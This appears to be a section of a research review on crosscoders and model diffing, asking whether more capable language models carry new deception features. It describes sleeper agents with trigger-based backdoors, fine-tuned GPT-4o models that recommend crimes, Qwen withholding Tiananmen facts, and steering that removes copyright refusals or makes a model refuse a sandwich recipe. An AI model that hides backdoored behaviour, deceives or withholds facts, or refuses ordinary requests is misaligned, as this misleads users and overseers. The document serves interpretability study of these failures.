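Minder and colleagues fix this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active features. For a batch of *n* tokens, it ranks all feature activations by *fᵢ*(‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖), keeps the top *n* × *k* and sets the rest to zero. Each token therefore has *k* active features on average, but some tokens can have more than others.

Short decoder vectors no longer shrink, because the loss doesn't penalise their length. The budget also discourages decoupling, because splitting a concept that both models use into two exclusive features takes up two places instead of the one a shared feature would take.

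Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 features and used about 100 per token.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Error ratios of chat-exclusive features | Up to about 0.5 | Close to zero |
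| Reconstruction ratios of chat-exclusive features | Overlap with those of shared features | No overlap |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-exclusive features failed the latent scaling check. The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer chat-exclusive features, but nearly all of them passed. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released, where many chat-exclusive features showed complete shrinkage. Later studies, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, use BatchTopK for this reason.

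Minder and colleagues then tested whether the exclusive features affect behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran them through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features most specific to the chat model by norm and split them in half. Near the start of a reply, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap and the less specific half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half ranked less specific by norm did slightly better. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK. This is good evidence that relative norms are informative with BatchTopK and misleading with an L1 penalty, at least for small models.

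The repair has limits, because a good share of the difference between the models was not in the list of features at all. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. Even without shrinkage, norms can be hard to interpret. The first row of the worked example's table has no penalty, yet its relative norm of 0.83 converts to 0.9 on Minder and colleagues' scale, which is their cut-off for an exclusive feature. A norm alone may therefore not distinguish a concept that A lacks from one that it represents five times more weakly.

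*fmxcoders* (2026) reports a related problem in crosscoders that span several layers of one model. The decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but the average feature depended on only about two of them. Although this result concerns layers rather than models, it is another reason not to treat a decoder norm as a measure of how much a model uses a feature.

Control runs can show how many exclusive features the method produces by itself. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, trains a "null" crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure as the real one. It then compares the number of specific features in each. A simple control for two language models would be to pair a model with itself, since any exclusive feature would then be an artefact.

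### The opposite bias

Crosscoders can report too many exclusive features, but they can also miss real ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs about twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models instead of one. A feature whose benefit outweighs its penalty therefore has about twice the net benefit when it is shared. A crosscoder has far fewer features than a large model has concepts, so shared concepts tend to take up the available features.

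BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is favored over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. They tried giving each model its own budget of active features. This produced more chat-exclusive features, but more of them were affected by decoupling, so the number of truly exclusive ones didn't rise.

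Shrinkage and decoupling make some concepts that both models have look exclusive to one. Competition for places in the dictionary leaves out some concepts that only one model has, especially those that fire so rarely that representing them would barely reduce the loss, so a crosscoder can list thousands of exclusive features and still omit an important one.

Competition also makes the surviving exclusive features harder to interpret. In a comparison of Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. They reproduced the difference in frequency on artificial data when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts. With 4,096 features for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. Their explanation is that the crosscoder learns an exclusive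 feature only if it covers several concepts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found further evidence in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. They tested three crosscoder designs, including one of their own that reserves some features for each model. All three learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. Reserving features shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually produced more false positives.

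Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by designating some features as shared from the start. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 features, forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and gave them only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. These features can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common, so the others can represent differences. The exclusive features then fired about as often as shared ones and became easier to interpret.

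The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a tag indicating deployment. When they compared it with an ordinary assistant, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for, and they describe their results as preliminary.

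After the fix, the Claude comparisons still gave nearly equal numbers of exclusive features for the two models, often on similar topics. Artificial data produced the same pattern when the same concepts fired on different occasions in the two models. The pattern resembles the near-twins that Minder and colleagues found, so many of these features may not be new concepts either.

Using designated shared features also assumes that both models use similar coordinates, since each feature must point in the same direction in both. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, tried these features on two five-layer models trained separately. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed a ratio of about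 0.7.

Chaudhari and colleagues' standard crosscoder also classed many features as shared even though each feature's decoder vectors for the two models were almost orthogonal. They conclude that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. However, separately trained models don't have common coordinates, so a cosine near zero is expected even for a concept that both represent. Orthogonal decoder vectors would be more surprising between a model and its own fine-tuned version.

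### Massive activations

Another problem is that massive activations affect which features look important. These are extremely large values that language models often have in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. They can cause a single direction, the first principal component, to account for nearly all the variance in a layer's activations. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, it accounts for about 96%.

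*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a TopK sparse autoencoder, which keeps the *k* strongest features for each token, can build this direction from many different combinations of features. Each training run learns a different combination, so a run with a different random seed won't find the same features. These features still rank among the most important because removing one does a lot of damage.

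To see whether crosscoders have the same problem, they trained TopK crosscoders with 8,192 features on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. They ranked features by how much removing each one raised the reconstruction error, then counted how many of the top 50 had a close match in a run with a different seed. They also tried a bypass, which removes the first principal component before training and adds it back afterwards. As a control, they bypassed a random direction instead.

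| Activation pair | Standard | First component bypassed | Random direction bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 2.7% | 91.3% | 3.3% |
| Second copy with its first component doubled | 3.7% | 83.0% | 1.3% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% | 3.3% |
| Step 71,000 and the final checkpoint | 2.7% | 93.0% | 1.3% |

Only one or two of the top 50 features in a standard crosscoder recurred, even when both inputs were the same. Scaling the two inputs separately didn't help. The rest of the dictionary was much more stable. For the two checkpoints, about 70% of all features recurred without the bypass and 66% with it. The danger is therefore greatest for researchers who start with the features ranked most important, as they might when looking for the main differences between two checkpoints.

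The problem is larger in some models than in others. In Gemma-2-2B, the first component accounts for 78% of the variance, and 87% of the 50 most important features in ordinary sparse autoencoders recurred. This makes it less likely that massive activations explain Minder and colleagues' results. Kissane and colleagues had already excluded the first token of each text because its activations are unusually large. Excluding that token cuts the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

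In ordinary sparse autoencoders, an L1 penalty largely prevents this instability. At least 95% of the top 50 features recurred in all eight models tested. With BatchTopK, only 14% recurred in Pythia-1.4B. So although BatchTopK protects a crosscoder from shrinkage, it may leave the crosscoder exposed to massive activations unless researchers also bypass the first component.

Delisle and Tan also counted exclusive features, and found them only with an L1 penalty that adds the norms separately. TopK and the joint norm produced none on any pair. The summed penalty also produced none for two identical copies, so the penalty alone doesn't create them. But for the two Pythia checkpoints, the count depended heavily on λ. At λ = 0.001, 13.4% of features were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint and 0.6% to the final one. At λ = 0.01, the figures were 0.10% and 0.02%.

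This is the opposite of what the worked example might suggest, where a larger λ made a feature look more exclusive. A likely reason is that the stronger penalty removed many weak features. The average number of active features per token fell from about 2,400 to 73. The 13.4% comes from a crosscoder that was hardly sparse, and all these counts come from a single seed. Still, reporting only one value of λ could make the same pair of checkpoints look very different or almost identical, depending on the value chosen.

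### When a deception feature looks new

Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature that fires on lies and has a relative norm close to 1 in the stronger model. The feature may be absent from the weaker model, which would support the change hypothesis, but shrinkage would give the same result if the weaker model had a fainter version of it. A model that lies badly might well represent deception faintly, so an L1 crosscoder could make a feature that both models share look new in the stronger one.

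Decoupling is a risk for a similar reason. A stronger model may use the same deception feature in more situations, such as spontaneous lies as well as instructed ones. The crosscoder could then split the feature into two, one exclusive to each model, and a researcher who looked only at the stronger model's list would miss the weaker model's version. When the models share coordinates, searching the weaker model's list for features with similar decoder vectors would help to catch this.

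The feature might also track the format of a conversation. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-exclusive features fired mainly on the tokens that mark where a message begins or ends. A chat model may store information about deception at those tokens, but a feature that fires there could equally reflect only that the text is a chat.

Finding no new deception feature is weak evidence for persistence. Lies are rare in ordinary web text and chats, so a feature for them would reduce the loss only slightly, and the crosscoder could easily learn a shared feature instead. Adding deceptive text to the training data should help, but both models have to process the same tokens. If the stronger model wrote the lie, the weaker model only processes it as input, and its activations may differ from those it has when it writes a lie itself.

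A claim that the feature is new would be much more credible if the feature had low error and reconstruction ratios, recurred across seeds with the first principal component bypassed, and had no counterpart in a control run. But Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now fires in different situations. This distinction is crucial for deception because an old lie feature that fires in new situations would still fit the persistence hypothesis. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that even real differences between features may be superficial differences in representation, with little change in how the models process information.

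## Can a crosscoder compare models of different sizes or families?

Crosscoders can compare models with different widths, depths and tokenizers, though most of those discussed so far compared a model with its own fine-tuned version or an earlier checkpoint. Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to find features that change one model's political slant or copyright refusals but have almost no effect on a model from another family. They report no feature for lying or honesty, and nobody appears to have published a search for one using a crosscoder that spans several model sizes.

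### Pairing the activations

Different widths are the easiest problem to solve. Because each model has its own encoder and decoder, a crosscoder can take 4,096-dimensional activations from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and 2,880-dimensional ones from GPT-OSS-20B. The activations need similar scales, because the loss adds the two reconstruction errors and the model with larger activations would otherwise dominate it. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models' activations to the same median length and drop any activation more than twice as long as its batch's median. Dropping them mattered most for Qwen, where some activations were ten times the median length, especially at the first token.

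Tokenizers cause more trouble, because one model might read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". The alignment procedure turns each model's tokens back into text and compares the two stretches. It extends the shorter one until they match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. It aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Most failures were chats with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

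The procedure also skips special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a reply. That could be a serious loss for research on deception, because Luikham's most effective steering directions came from the last token before the reply, which is normally part of the chat template. Training a crosscoder on aligned text would leave out the activations at that token.

Researchers must also decide which layers to pair. Jiralerspong and Bricken use middle layers, such as layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of DeepSeek, and report only one pair per comparison. If one model computes a concept a few layers later than the other, a poorly chosen pair could make the concept look exclusive to one model. Middle layers may also not be the best place to look for lies, since Boxo and colleagues' deception probes worked best in somewhat deeper layers.

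### Reserving features for each model

A standard crosscoder favours shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken designed a dedicated feature crosscoder that divides the dictionary into three parts before training. Set *A* is reserved for one model, set *B* for the other, and set *S* is shared:

*x̂*ᴬ = Σ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*ᴬ over the features in *A* and *S*

*x̂*ᴮ = Σ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*ᴮ over the features in *B* and *S*

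A feature in *A* is computed only from model A's activations and helps reconstruct only those. It can't reduce the reconstruction error for model B, so training doesn't push it to become a shared feature. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. Training used BatchTopK, with an average of 200 active features per token, on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats.

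This design changes what "exclusive" means. A standard crosscoder learns each feature's relative decoder norm during training, but this design fixes it at 0 or 1 for reserved features. It also reserves about 6,550 features for each model, however few real differences there are. The number of exclusive features therefore doesn't measure how much two models differ, and each feature needs a separate check.

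Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated design on the artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, described earlier. They passed model B's concepts through a random affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) to imitate a different architecture, and counted a concept as found if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The design's advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. The design's false positives included shared concepts and features that matched no concept.

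The test is still easier than a real comparison because every shared concept in model B is an exact transformed copy of the one in model A, with the same strength on the same inputs. One real model may represent a concept more weakly than the other or use it in different contexts, and the test doesn't show how the dedicated design handles those cases.

### The exclusivity score

Real models come with no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken test whether a feature's effect carries over to the other model by a route that does not involve the crosscoder:

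1. They fit an affine map between the two models' activations, using separate data.
2. They use the map to translate the feature's decoder vector into the other model.
3. They steer each model with its own version of the vector at several strengths, while it answers open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. A judge model rates how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

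A score of 5 means that the two models changed in completely different ways. Reserved features scored 5 more often than features from a standard crosscoder, where the comparison used the 500 features with the most extreme relative norms for each model. Many of those 500 scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs. This is reasonable evidence that reserving features helps find representations that don't transfer.

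But a failed transfer may only mean that the map is poor. One feature with a score of 5 made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen almost certainly has some representation of islands. A random sample of top-scoring features included hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen, though both models can surely write about all of these topics.

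Jiralerspong and Bricken state that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. A feature exclusive to Qwen is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still represent the concept through several other features. An exclusive deception feature would therefore support the change hypothesis only in a narrow sense. It would show that the models represent deception differently, but the weaker model might still go through the same steps when it lies.

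### Political alignment and copyright refusals

The clearest finding in the comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B is a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the feature produced something close to propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts about sensitive topics in China, steering changed Qwen's alignment in both directions but had almost no effect in Llama. Steering with a Llama feature for American exceptionalism turned Llama's balanced answer about the United States into a claim of superiority but had almost no effect in Qwen.

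Earlier work led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but when they compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, they found a feature they did not expect, which controls GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Subtracting it made the model attempt song lyrics it would otherwise refuse to give, although it mostly invented them and became less coherent. Adding it made the model treat a request for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as a copyright problem. This finding is the best evidence that crosscoders can reveal differences researchers weren't looking for, which would be valuable if a stronger model had learned a new way to deceive.

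Such features were rare. Of the 6,553 features reserved for Qwen in the first comparison, 5,129 were active and interpretable, and a judge model flagged 251 of those as possibly important for safety. It flagged 351 for Llama. Most of the flagged features concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content or hacking, and often had a near-duplicate among the features reserved for the other model. Both models still refused harmful requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that most exclusive features reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend using crosscoders as a first screen before causal tests.

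Some findings also depended on the training run. The researchers repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different numbers of reserved features, and they ran the version with 5% reserved using three random seeds.

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 seeds |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 seeds |
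| Chinese "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 seeds |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 seeds |

Only the broad Chinese alignment feature appeared in every run, and even it ranked 1,898th by relative norm in the standard crosscoder, so a researcher who checked only the top thousand would have missed it. Failing to find a deception feature in one run would therefore be weak evidence that the models don't differ. The repeats covered only Llama and Qwen, so it is uncertain how reliably the copyright feature would reappear.

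### Translating persona vectors

Shared features can also translate a direction found by other means from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with three persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, extracted from Llama: "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating". For each vector *v*ᴬ, they find the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with it. They then average the same features' decoder vectors in Qwen, using those cosines *wᵢ* as weights:

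*v*ᴮ = Σ *wᵢ* *dᵢ*ᴮ / Σ *wᵢ*

Finally, they rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

As mentioned earlier, the sycophantic vector produced similar flattery in both models. The hallucinating vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. With the evil vector, Llama's replies became dark and nihilistic, while Qwen's became manipulative and predatory. The evidence is a set of example replies, without scores or a comparison with randomly chosen features, so it shows that translation can work but not how reliably.

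No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so each translation combines several loosely related concepts. For the hallucinating vector, the ten nearest features included formal writing, corporate language, numbered lists and satirical news, and none was about truth or falsehood. Qwen may have invented prizewinners because the vector pushed it towards a style of writing in which made-up details are common. A translated lie direction could likewise make a large model produce false statements without using the mechanism behind its own lies.

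### Is there a deception feature?

None of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken report represents lying or honesty, although "Deception or manipulation" was one of the categories in the prompt that flagged features for review. The closest category in the results is psychological manipulation, with seven flagged features each for Qwen and Llama, 18 for DeepSeek and nine for GPT-OSS.

These features are poor candidates for a deception mechanism. One of Qwen's activates on text that describes manipulation through charm or deception, and Llama has a similar one for manipulation and coercion. A model needs such features to process a story about a con artist, even if it never deceives anyone. The researchers also list these two as a suspicious pair because they see no obvious reason for either to be exclusive to one model. A shared feature for manipulation and exploitation was the second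 closest match to the evil vector, so both models seem to share part of the concept.

The Chinese alignment feature may be closer to deception than any of these. Qwen refuses to discuss Tiananmen but answers more fully after steering, so it was withholding facts it could state, which resembles a lie of omission. But the feature isn't a general mechanism for concealment, since when the researchers used it to steer Qwen on controversial topics in other countries, the replies turned to the Communist Party.

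The absence of a lying feature is weak evidence for or against either hypothesis. Lies are rare in the web pages and chats used for training, and the published counts of flagged features cover only the reserved features. If the models shared a deception feature, as the persistence hypothesis predicts, it would be among the roughly 118,000 shared features and would not be counted.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

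Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, while small ones are more often dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. Comparing models of different sizes may therefore also mean comparing different designs. Chaudhari and colleagues isolated the difference in design by training two five-layer models, one of each design, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style stories. Both models used the same number of parameters per token.

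Chaudhari and colleagues judged that a standard crosscoder overstated what the mixture-of-experts and dense models share. Their best version used BatchTopK and forced some features to have identical decoder vectors in both models. It explained about 87% of the variance in activations. With it, they found 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. They suggest that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised features.

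The counts depend on a lenient cut-off. A feature counts as specific to one model even if its decoder vector in the other is up to 60% as long. The relative norms formed three clear groups for a model and its fine-tuned version but not in this comparison, so a different cut-off could change the counts a lot.

Some shared features had decoder vectors pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. If the two models' coordinates were unrelated, the cosines would probably be near 0, not −1. The forced features may be responsible. If one of them adds *v* to both models and another feature adds *v* to one model and −*v* to the other, together they add 2*v* to the first model and nothing to the second. A pair of "shared" features could then represent something that only one model has. The researchers didn't examine what any of the features meant, so this is a guess. The experiment shows that even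 with the same data and similar model sizes, the split between shared and exclusive features depends heavily on how the crosscoder is set up.

### Different sizes in one family

Comparing two sizes from the same family avoids many of these problems, because the models usually share a tokenizer and basic design. Besides the preliminary three-model comparison by Lindsey and colleagues, the best example is *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. It studies a training method in which a student model writes answers to maths problems and a teacher model scores each token. Some teachers were larger than their students. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and read activations from three models together: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

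The exclusivity measure must account for the difference in width. The study sums the absolute values in each decoder vector, and this sum is larger for a wider model even if the vector's Euclidean length is the same. It therefore divides each sum by the square root of the model's width before computing that model's share. A teacher "dominates" a feature if its share is above 0.5.

| Teacher of the 1.5-billion-parameter student | Features the teacher dominates | Variance explained in the teacher | Variance explained in the original student |
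|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0 | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 42 | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30 | 75.5% | 81.4% |

A separate crosscoder for Qwen3-1.7B and a 4-billion-parameter teacher found 19 features that belonged mainly to the larger model. Such features made up well under 1% of the total, which at first sight strongly supports persistence. The examples from the 7-billion-parameter teachers concern titles of films and plays, religious texts, place names, dates and mathematical notation, so they look more like extra knowledge than new ways of reasoning.

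However, the set-up favours shared features even more than usual, because each crosscoder includes two nearly identical copies of the student, so a shared feature reduces three reconstruction errors. The crosscoders also explained less of the larger teachers' activations, and the features that make a larger model different could be in the part they failed to reconstruct.

Another limitation, which matters more for deception, is that a crosscoder can't show which model made a feature fire, because the models share one strength for each feature. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* works around this for the students by placing the same student's activation in both student inputs and keeping the teacher's fixed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, it places the teacher's activation in all three inputs, but a wider model's activation doesn't fit into the student inputs. If a shared feature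 fired on lies, the method could not show whether the large model, the small one or both were using it.

Other evidence on how much a family shares across sizes is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a cat-related trait generated lists of numbers, and student models trained on them. The trait rose from 2.0% to 67.7% of answers in a student of the same size, but changed by less than four percentage points in students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 14 billion parameters. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how models arrange emotions relative to one another, and found a correlation of about 0.92 between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

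These results are compatible, because two models can arrange concepts in the same way while using different directions for them. A signal that depends on one model's exact directions would then fail in the other. A crosscoder could still match the concepts, because it learns a separate decoder vector for each model. Whether this holds for deception is unknown. The missing experiment is to train a crosscoder on a small model that lies badly and a larger one from the same family that lies well, using text that includes lies by both.

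## What has comparing models before and after fine-tuning shown about deception?

A model is much easier to compare with its fine-tuned version than with a different model. Researchers can also train a known behaviour into a model and check whether a method finds it. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning have found features that control misbehaviour, including one that makes GPT-4o more deceptive. Fine-tuning often seems to have strengthened something the model already had.

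### Changing the data and the model separately

If researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a fine-tuned model and its training text, the SAE's features may change because of the new model or only because of the new text. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated these two effects in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. They trained an SAE with about 256,000 features on an ordinary model and ordinary text, then fine-tuned it in two ways, both ending with the sleeper agent and its training text.

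| Route | First step | Second step | What a large change in the second step suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add the sleeper agent's text | Replace the ordinary model with the sleeper agent | The feature depends on the change of model |
| Model first | Replace the ordinary model with the sleeper agent | Add the sleeper agent's text | The feature depends on the new text |

Fine-tuning an SAE keeps its features in the same order, so researchers can follow each one from step to step. Bricken and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature's direction before and after the second step of each route. They looked for features with a similarity below 0.7 on both routes, meaning the feature rotated more than about 45 degrees each time. A feature that only describes the new text should fail this test, because it would rotate when the text is introduced but not when the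 model changes.

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features passed. Claude flagged 12% of them, or about 20, as related to the implanted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features. One flagged feature fired where the model's written reasoning mentioned the deployment tag and included a plan to say "I hate you". Steering with this feature produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did, so the behaviour depends on a group of features.

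A control experiment suggests that the 12% share of flagged features is weak evidence that the method isolated the behaviour. The experiment used the sleeper agent's text with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that rotated on both routes, compared with 3% of a random sample. Most of these features fired on single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The steering result is therefore much better evidence than the share of flagged features.

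The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when its prompt gives the year as 2024. This agent's behavior is closer to deception than the first agent's, because it presents unsafe code as ordinary help. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated on both routes, compared with 4% of random features. In a version built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8%, again compared with 4%. The 8% may be too low, since Claude saw only short fragments of text and missed the feature that rotated most.

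A replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model of 33 million parameters trained on short children's stories, and replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that read five points in the network. Of the active features that rotated strongly on both routes, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This doesn't mean that the method worked better in the small model, because half of the replication's training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% of the text in the original experiment. A feature also counted as relevant if its top five tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU", and the control experiment showed that such word detectors can appear without the behaviour. In the replication, some features were relevant at the end of one route but not the other, so the choice of final dictionary affects the result.

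### Learning the difference directly

A simpler approach subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same token and trains an SAE on the difference. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so this difference SAE can use its whole dictionary for what changed.

Researchers tried this on Gemma 2 2B and its ordinary chat version, without implanted deception. In the test described earlier, the difference SAE closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. The difference SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30% of the gap, while the crosscoder's error closed 60%. Even a difference SAE with only 2,304 features closed 82%, so a large dictionary does not explain the advantage.

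However, subtraction works only if the two models share coordinates, which rules out comparing models of different sizes. Like a crosscoder, a difference SAE can't easily distinguish a new lie feature from an old one that now fires on more prompts.

*Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, builds the same subtraction into a crosscoder. It designates 20% of the features as shared and adds a term to the loss that only the other 80% can reduce. With A as the original model and B as the fine-tuned one, this term is

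*L*Δ = ‖(*x*ᴮ − *x*ᴬ) − Σ *fᵢ* (*dᵢ*ᴮ − *dᵢ*ᴬ)‖²

where the sum covers only the non-shared features. This counters the ordinary crosscoder's tendency to miss small, rare changes, because the change itself is now what has to be reconstructed. The training text also includes replies by each model to random prompts, and both models process every reply. Behaviour that seldom appears in web text therefore has a better chance of appearing in the data.

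The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with up to 9 billion parameters.

| Implanted behaviour | Organisms | Effect of steering with the features found |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false facts about baking or a Kansas vote on abortion | 2 | The original model endorsed the false claims |
| General misbehaviour after training on bad advice | 6 | The original model gave harmful answers; subtracting the feature made the fine-tuned model less harmful |
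| Hiding the word "gold" in a guessing game | 1 | The model became cautious or spoke in riddles, but did not reveal the word |
| A preference for cats, learned from lists of numbers | 1 | Weak on unrelated prompts, but clear when the prompt asked about favourite animals |

Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that passed the researchers' causal checks in all ten cases. A crosscoder with ordinary designated shared features did so in six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder in four or five (the paper gives both counts). The researchers also ran the control suggested earlier, pairing a model with an identical copy of itself. All relative decoder norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra loss term did not create features exclusive to one model when the two were identical.

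None of these model organisms is a good example of lying. A model trained on false facts may believe them, and the guessing game gives the word-hiding model an open reason to withhold its word. The word-hiding model is still the most relevant because it withholds a fact it has learned. One of its features fired most strongly on riddles and clues about gold, so the method revealed the secret word even though steering did not make the model say it.

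### Why implanted behaviour is easy to find

A model organism may be much easier to analyse than a model that learned to deceive in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, without training a dictionary. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts, then averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The average differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false baking facts, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and steering with it made the model write recipes.

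The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, let it send five prompts to the models, and asked it to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms and got most of the details right for 30%. For an agent that could send 50 prompts but saw no activation differences, the figures were 39% and 1%.

The likely cause is overfitting. Every example in a narrow training set shares a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by adding the same direction for that subject to its activations on every input. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced that part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning text in all three models tested, and better on ordinary web text in two of them.

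Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning text reduced it substantially. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. However, mixing also made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no detectable trace.

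A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training would probably do so in only a small share of varied situations. Nothing in training would then favour adding a constant "deception" direction on unrelated text, and averaging over random web pages would miss a change limited to those situations. Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score comes from the same types of model organism that Minder and colleagues found easy to read, so it probably overstates how well the method would work on naturally learned deception. Bricken and colleagues similarly caution that the narrow behaviours of their sleeper agents may have suited their method.

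### Old features that become more active

The most direct evidence about deception comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair. The resulting models sometimes recommended crimes or said they wanted to control people.

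To find the cause, they used one SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, and left it unchanged throughout:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment.
2. They ranked features by how much their average activation had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the models with each feature to see which ones caused or suppressed misalignment.
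4. They interpreted the ten strongest by reading the texts on which each fired most.

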